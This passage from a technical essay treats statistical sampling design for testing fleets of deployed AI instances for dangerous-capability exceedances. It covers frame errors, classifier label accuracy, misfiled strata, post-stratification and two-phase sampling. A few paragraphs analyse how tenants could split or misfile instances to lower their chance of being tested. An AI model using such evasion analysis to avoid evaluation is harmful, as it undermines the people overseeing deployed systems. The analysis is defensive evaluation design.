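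More information is lost when analysts link records from different systems. To compare customers with other US public companies, the researchers matched accounts to stock-market listings using a curated list and a language model. They counted companies without a match as non-adopters, but note that these companies may still use AI in other ways. They matched 534 listings to usage and had to drop 117 of them, 50 because there were no financial years to compare and 67 because all the usage came after the last available financial year. A provider that looked up its tenants' sizes in a business database would have similar problems. Matching can also create duplicates, and an instance with two entries in the frame has two chances of selection.

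The researchers had job titles for only some of the users, recorded at a single point in time, so the titles don't reflect later transfers between departments. A small language model sorted the titles into groups without any other information. As a check, the paper lists the most common titles in each group, but it gives no error rate. "Assistant professor" is among the five most common titles in the group for students, trainees and interns.

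Labeling may also begin after an instance has done some of its work. The classifier that sorted messages by task was available only from October 30, 2025, and the sample with task labels covers little more than half of the 1,764 organizations with job titles. An instance that did all its chemistry work before labeling began would have no chemistry label.

Some usage tables are samples. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) took consumer messages from a table that held only a sample of the traffic, and the sampling rate had changed over time. The study adjusted its weights to correct for this. Without that adjustment, a provider would mistake changes in the sampling rate for changes in how busy its instances were. The study also excluded users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, logged-out users, deleted conversations and banned accounts.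 These exclusions are reasonable for a study of how people use a product, but leaving everyone who opted out off a sampling frame would remove live instances.

Records also go out of date. The Census Bureau draws a new frame every year for its business survey, but the sample it used from July 2025 to July 2026 came from a 2023 register. The Bureau used newer files to remove businesses that had closed, but its methodology describes no step for adding new ones. The Bureau also leaves out businesses without an industry code. A two-year-old list would be too old for sampling AI instances, because their use can change within months. OpenAI reports that the gap in use between the heaviest business customers and typical ones tripled in five months.

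*Stratification and Computation of Allocations in Business Surveys* (Le Gleut) describes a French register that gives each business a "probability of existence". A provider could do the same for instances, since users abandon and erase them. If the evaluator draws an instance that no longer exists, they should record that rather than replace it. They can then use the share of erased instances in the sample to estimate how many listed instances still exist.

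Even an accurate usage count can be a poor measure of an instance's experience. A scheduled job that asks the same question every minute generates 525,600 messages a year, and the instance probably learns nothing from them after the first day. OpenAI recommends tools that keep agents working until a task is finished, and an agent stuck on one task could produce tokens for hours.

Tenants may also have reasons to look small, for example if busy instances face more tests. A tenant could spread one instance's work over ten accounts that share its skills. Under the Neyman allocation for the example fleet, an extreme instance has a 7.2% chance of being in the sample. If the ten new instances all count as light, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is 4.8%. If they count as moderate, it is 14.5%, so splitting would backfire. (Some incentives work the other way, since Microsoft's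 tuning service is open only to large tenants.)

Tenants' own statements can be wrong even when the tenants have no motive to mislead. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that in a Census survey some firms said their workers used AI for tasks but that the firm did not use AI, while others said the reverse.

### How often topic labels are wrong

Domain labels usually come from a language model, and several research groups have compared such labels with human ones. Their usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

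κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The next table combines the 2025 consumer study with four papers from 2026. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) shares its main title with the 2025 study but is a separate study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) covers people who ask for advice, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) examines how users judge models, and *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compares countries.

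| What the classifier labelled | Study | Kappa, classifier and humans | Kappa, humans among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to work or not | Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Work, coursework or personal | *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) | 0.82 | one annotator |
| Domain of use | *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* | 0.74 | – |
| Seven broad topics | *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* | 0.61 | 0.72 |
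| 25 narrow topics | *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* | 0.55–0.57 | 0.70 |
| Broad topic | Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Collaborative or directive message | *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* | 0.27 | 0.51 |

Classifiers do well on simple distinctions but worse on topics. People also disagree about topics, so some of the apparent error comes from vague categories. Most of the comparisons used only 100 to 200 messages or conversations.

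None of these classifiers had to recognize the domains relevant to dangerous capabilities. The task list that OpenAI's staff used for business customers has separate entries for cooking, beauty and spirituality, but none for chemistry or network security. A provider would therefore need its own classifier and would have to measure that classifier's errors itself.

Rare categories are the hardest to label. In the four-country study, one category covered conversations in which the user only expresses something and wants neither information nor a product. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that a human put in this category (recall), but only 35% of the conversations it put there belonged there (precision). The researchers treat their count for this category as an upper bound.

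Suppose a chemistry label with the same recall and precision were used on the fleet from the section on domains, where 1,000 of the 100,000 instances work on chemistry. The chemistry stratum would then contain 780 real chemistry instances and about 1,450 others, and the other 220 chemistry instances would be in the general stratum. With these labels, 1,000 stratified tests would be as precise as about 1,360 tests in a simple random sample, compared with 1,700 with perfect labels, so roughly half of the gain would remain.

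Labeling an instance from many messages averages out random mistakes but not a consistent tendency to over-label. If a classifier wrongly marks 1% of ordinary tasks as chemistry, an assistant with 3,000 ordinary tasks collects about 30 false chemistry labels, more than the cutoff of 20 suggested earlier. Errors like this would put the busiest instances in every rare domain. The evaluator can instead require 20 more chemistry labels than the classifier's error rate alone would produce.

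### Instances in the wrong stratum

Suppose the frame lists 200 of the 1,000 extreme instances as light, perhaps because their work went through the API. The frame then shows 70,200 light instances and 800 extreme ones. The evaluator doesn't know about the mistake and runs the usual 346, 343, 239 and 72 tests.

The estimate is still right on average. The stratum listed as light contains 130 exceedances, 70 from truly light instances and 60 from misfiled ones. A random sample from that stratum, with each sampled instance weighted by 70,200/346 ≈ 203, gives an estimate of 130 on average. The stratum listed as extreme contributes 240, and the other two are unchanged, so the total is still 940. This holds as long as the evaluator samples at random from each listed stratum and uses the listed sizes, regardless of why an instance was placed in a stratum.

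The fleet's estimate becomes less precise. The exceedance rate in the light stratum almost doubles, from 0.10% to 0.19%, and the variance of the estimate rises by 27%, from 4.08 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.19 × 10⁻⁶, which raises the standard error from 0.20 to 0.23 percentage points.

On average, about one of the 346 light tests goes to a misfiled instance. If that instance exceeds the threshold, it counts for 203 instances and adds 0.2 points to the estimate. This weight is right on average, even though the instance plainly belongs among the busiest 1,000 in the fleet. Most samples contain no misfiled instance that exceeds the threshold, and the large additions in the few that do make up, on average, for the 60 exceedances hidden in the light stratum.

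Mistaking light instances for extreme ones does less harm than the reverse. If scheduled jobs made 1,000 light instances look extreme, the extreme stratum would double in size and half its tests would go to light instances. The variance would rise by only about 9%, even though five times as many instances would be in the wrong stratum.

Deliberate misfiling could be worse than either. If owners had misfiled the 200 extreme instances as light to hide that all of them exceeded the threshold, the variance would almost double, to 7.9 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate would still be unbiased, because owners can influence which stratum an instance is in but not the random draw within it.

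Better allocation can't recover much of this loss, because the 200 extreme instances in the light stratum are mixed in with 70,000 that almost never exceed. An evaluator who knew they were there and allocated the tests optimally would still have a variance of 5.04 × 10⁻⁶.

### Moving instances after the test

The evaluator may discover during a test that an instance is in the wrong stratum, for example when one listed as light turns out to have completed 50,000 tasks and belongs in the extreme stratum. The evaluator might then move every misfiled instance in the sample to its correct stratum before calculating the result, but keep the listed stratum sizes.

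The remaining light tests then show the true light rate of 0.1%, which the analyst multiplies by 70,200 to get about 70 exceedances. The extreme tests show a rate of 30%, which the analyst multiplies by 800 to get 240. With the 220 moderate and 350 heavy exceedances, the total is 880 on average, so the expected estimate falls from 0.94% to 0.88%. The estimate now misses the 60 exceedances among the 200 misfiled instances because the analyst treats those instances as if they behaved like light ones.

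The simplest remedy is to keep every instance in the stratum from which the evaluator drew it, even if its use went from light to heavy after the provider made the list and before the test.

Post-stratification is a way to use the corrected information. It sorts the tested instances into their true classes and scales each class to its true size. If N_g is the true number of instances in class g, and each tested instance keeps the weight w of the stratum from which the evaluator drew it, the estimate is

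p̂ = (1/N) × Σ N_g × (sum of w over exceedances in g) / (sum of w over all tests in g)

In the example, each of the 72 tests from the extreme stratum has a weight of 11, and any misfiled instance in the sample has a weight of 203. Using the true sizes of 70,000 and 1,000 lowers the variance from 5.19 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, which recovers roughly half of the loss.

Giving all tested extreme instances equal weight would recover the whole loss only if the misfiled ones exceed as often as the others. If they exceeded at 60% instead of 30%, the true rate for the class would be 36%, but the equal-weight estimate would be about 30.4%, making the estimated fleet total too low by 56 instances. With only about one misfiled instance in the sample, the evaluator cannot meaningfully check whether the rates differ.

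The formula also needs true class totals from a source other than the sample. If the evaluator estimates N_g by adding up the weights of the sampled tests in each class, that sum cancels the denominator and the original estimate comes back. The totals might come from billing, if the billing system counts large accounts correctly but the usage records attach some of their traffic to the wrong instances. A wrong total brings the bias back. If the billing total were 1,200 extreme instances instead of the true 1,000, the estimate would include about 60 exceedances that don't exist. The totals must also date from the time the classes were measured.

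Post-stratification can also follow a simple random sample, which needs no usage records at the time of the draw. In the example fleet, it reduces the variance from 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ to about 8.6 × 10⁻⁶. That is much higher than the variance under Neyman allocation with the 200 misfiled instances, so flawed records can still be worth using. In *Post Stratification* (1979), Holt and Smith defended the method and argued that analysts should judge precision by how many units actually fell into each class. A sample that happened to contain four extreme instances is less informative about them than one that contained fifteen, even if both were drawn under the same design.

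### Instances missing from the list

Now suppose that the same 200 extreme instances are missing from the frame altogether. The frame has 99,800 instances, of which 880 exceed, so the estimate is 0.88% on average instead of 0.94%. If M of the N instances are missing, the shortfall is

(M/N) × (p_missing − p_listed)

which here is 0.002 × (0.30 − 0.0088), or 0.058 percentage points. If the missing instances resembled the listed ones, there would be no bias, but instances often go missing for reasons related to their use, such as running on another product.

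With 1,000 tests, a shortfall of 0.058 points is small compared with a standard error of 0.20. More tests reduce the standard error but not the shortfall. With 20,000 tests, the standard error is about 0.035 points, and an upper bound set 1.645 standard errors above the estimate would fall below the true rate in about half of samples instead of one in twenty.

Weighting cannot correct for instances missing from the usage records. When a tenant refuses a test, the evaluator still knows the instance's stratum and can raise the weights of similar instances. An unlisted instance cannot be selected, and the evaluator has no record of what it resembles. If the provider knows how many instances are missing, it can at least calculate a range for the fleet's rate. With 200 missing, the rate is 0.88% if none of them exceed the threshold and 1.08% if all of them do, before any sampling error.

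The provider can look for missing instances using a source other than the frame, such as a random sample of incoming requests, and check whether the instance behind each request is listed. If each of the 200 missing instances handled 50 times as much traffic as the average listed one, they would produce about 9% of all requests, and a check of 100 requests would almost certainly find some. If 1,000 requests all led to listed instances, the provider could say with 95% confidence that unlisted instances produce less than about 0.3% of traffic.

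That check would miss idle instances with powerful adapters. Storage records are better for finding them, because every memory store and adapter has to be kept on some machine. A provider could build the sampling frame from storage records and use the logs only to sort instances into strata.

### Designs that tolerate bad records

Instances with missing usage records should have their own stratum. A provider that wants a rate for its whole fleet can't leave them out, whereas the Census Bureau can leave out businesses without an industry code and define its target population accordingly. The provider also shouldn't treat a missing count as zero, because that would group the instance with lightly used ones.

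Suppose 2,000 instances, the 200 misfiled extreme ones and 1,800 light ones, have no volume record. Putting them in a separate stratum, which gets 53 tests under Neyman allocation, leaves the variance of the fleet estimate 6% above the ideal instead of 27%. The evaluator would have to guess that stratum's standard deviation, and should guess high.

Errors that leave no trace are harder to isolate, and the main protection against them is to make the sampling fractions more equal. The next table gives the variance, in units of 10⁻⁶, of four designs with 1,000 tests. The evaluator allocates the tests using the listed stratum sizes and, for Neyman allocation, the original exceedance rates. The last column gives the variance when the frame lists half of the heavy and half of the extreme instances as light.

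| Design | Correct records | 200 extreme listed as light | Half of heavy and extreme listed as light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 4.1 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| Square root of stratum size | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Proportional | 8.3 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Simple random | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

Proportional allocation is barely affected by misfiling, because every tested instance has the same weight, but its variance starts so high that it still does worse than the other allocations here. Square-root allocation has 10% more variance than Neyman allocation when the records are right and does better when they are very wrong, so it is a reasonable choice for a first round, before anyone has checked the records. A minimum number of tests per stratum helps against misleading pilots but does little here, because the misfiled instances are in the largest stratum, which already has more tests than any sensible minimum.

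Samplers can also choose stratum boundaries that allow for units being placed in the wrong stratum. Rivest tried this on Swedish municipalities in a 2005 paper that appears in French in Statistics Canada's *Techniques d'enquête*. He divided the municipalities into five strata by their 1984 real estate values to estimate their 1985 tax revenue with a standard error of 5%. The usual Lavallée–Hidiroglou method, which assumes that the two variables are the same, gave a sample size of only 19 municipalities. The actual standard error was 7.3% with Neyman allocation and 8.3% with the method's original 1988 allocation.

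When he modelled revenue as a noisy function of real estate value, the method required 28 municipalities, and the error fell to 5.7%. An evaluator could instead give the old method a stricter target. With a target of 3.6%, it also required 28 municipalities and had the same actual error, though its take-all stratum had 13 members instead of five or six.

Rivest's other model, random replacement, is closer to misfiling. It assumes that a small share of units, ε, have a true value that is like a random draw from the whole population. With ε at 2%, the design needed 37 municipalities and had an error of 5.5%. It needed a larger sample than the regression design because the model fitted these data less well. It tested at least 9.3% of every stratum, whereas the original designs tested as little as 1% or 2%. According to its documentation, the R package mentioned earlier, *Collection of Functions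 for Univariate Stratification of Survey Populations*, includes this model and another for units that have ceased to exist.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the random-replacement model changes the design much less. The expected rate in a stratum becomes (1 − ε)pₕ + εp, where p is the fleet's rate. With ε at 2%, the light stratum's rate rises from 0.10% to 0.117%, and Neyman allocation gives it 365 tests instead of 346. A high minimum fraction in every stratum would be worthwhile only if the provider wants the exceedance rate per interaction, because a very busy instance listed as light could badly distort that estimate.

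The provider can measure volume itself before it decides what to test, instead of relying on the usage records. Neyman proposed this approach, now called two-phase sampling, in 1938. The evaluator draws a large random sample, takes a quick measurement of each member, forms strata from the measurements, and runs the full test on some members of each stratum. Here the quick measurement could be a count of completed tasks in each instance's memory store, if the provider has permission to read it.

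With 10,000 instances in the large sample and 1,000 tests, the variance is the usual Neyman variance plus the between-stratum variance divided by 10,000. That is 4.08 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.10 × 10⁻⁶, about 2.5% more than with perfect records. At ten seconds per instance, the counting would take about 28 hours of computing time. The large sample still has to come from a complete frame, because two-phase sampling doesn't correct for instances missing from the frame.

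A smaller check can at least show whether the problem is serious. Comparing the usage records of 1,000 randomly chosen light instances with their memory stores would find about three of the 200 misfiled extreme instances, and would find none about 6% of the time. Three cases are too few to estimate well how many instances are misfiled, but they would be reason enough for the provider to look for the cause.
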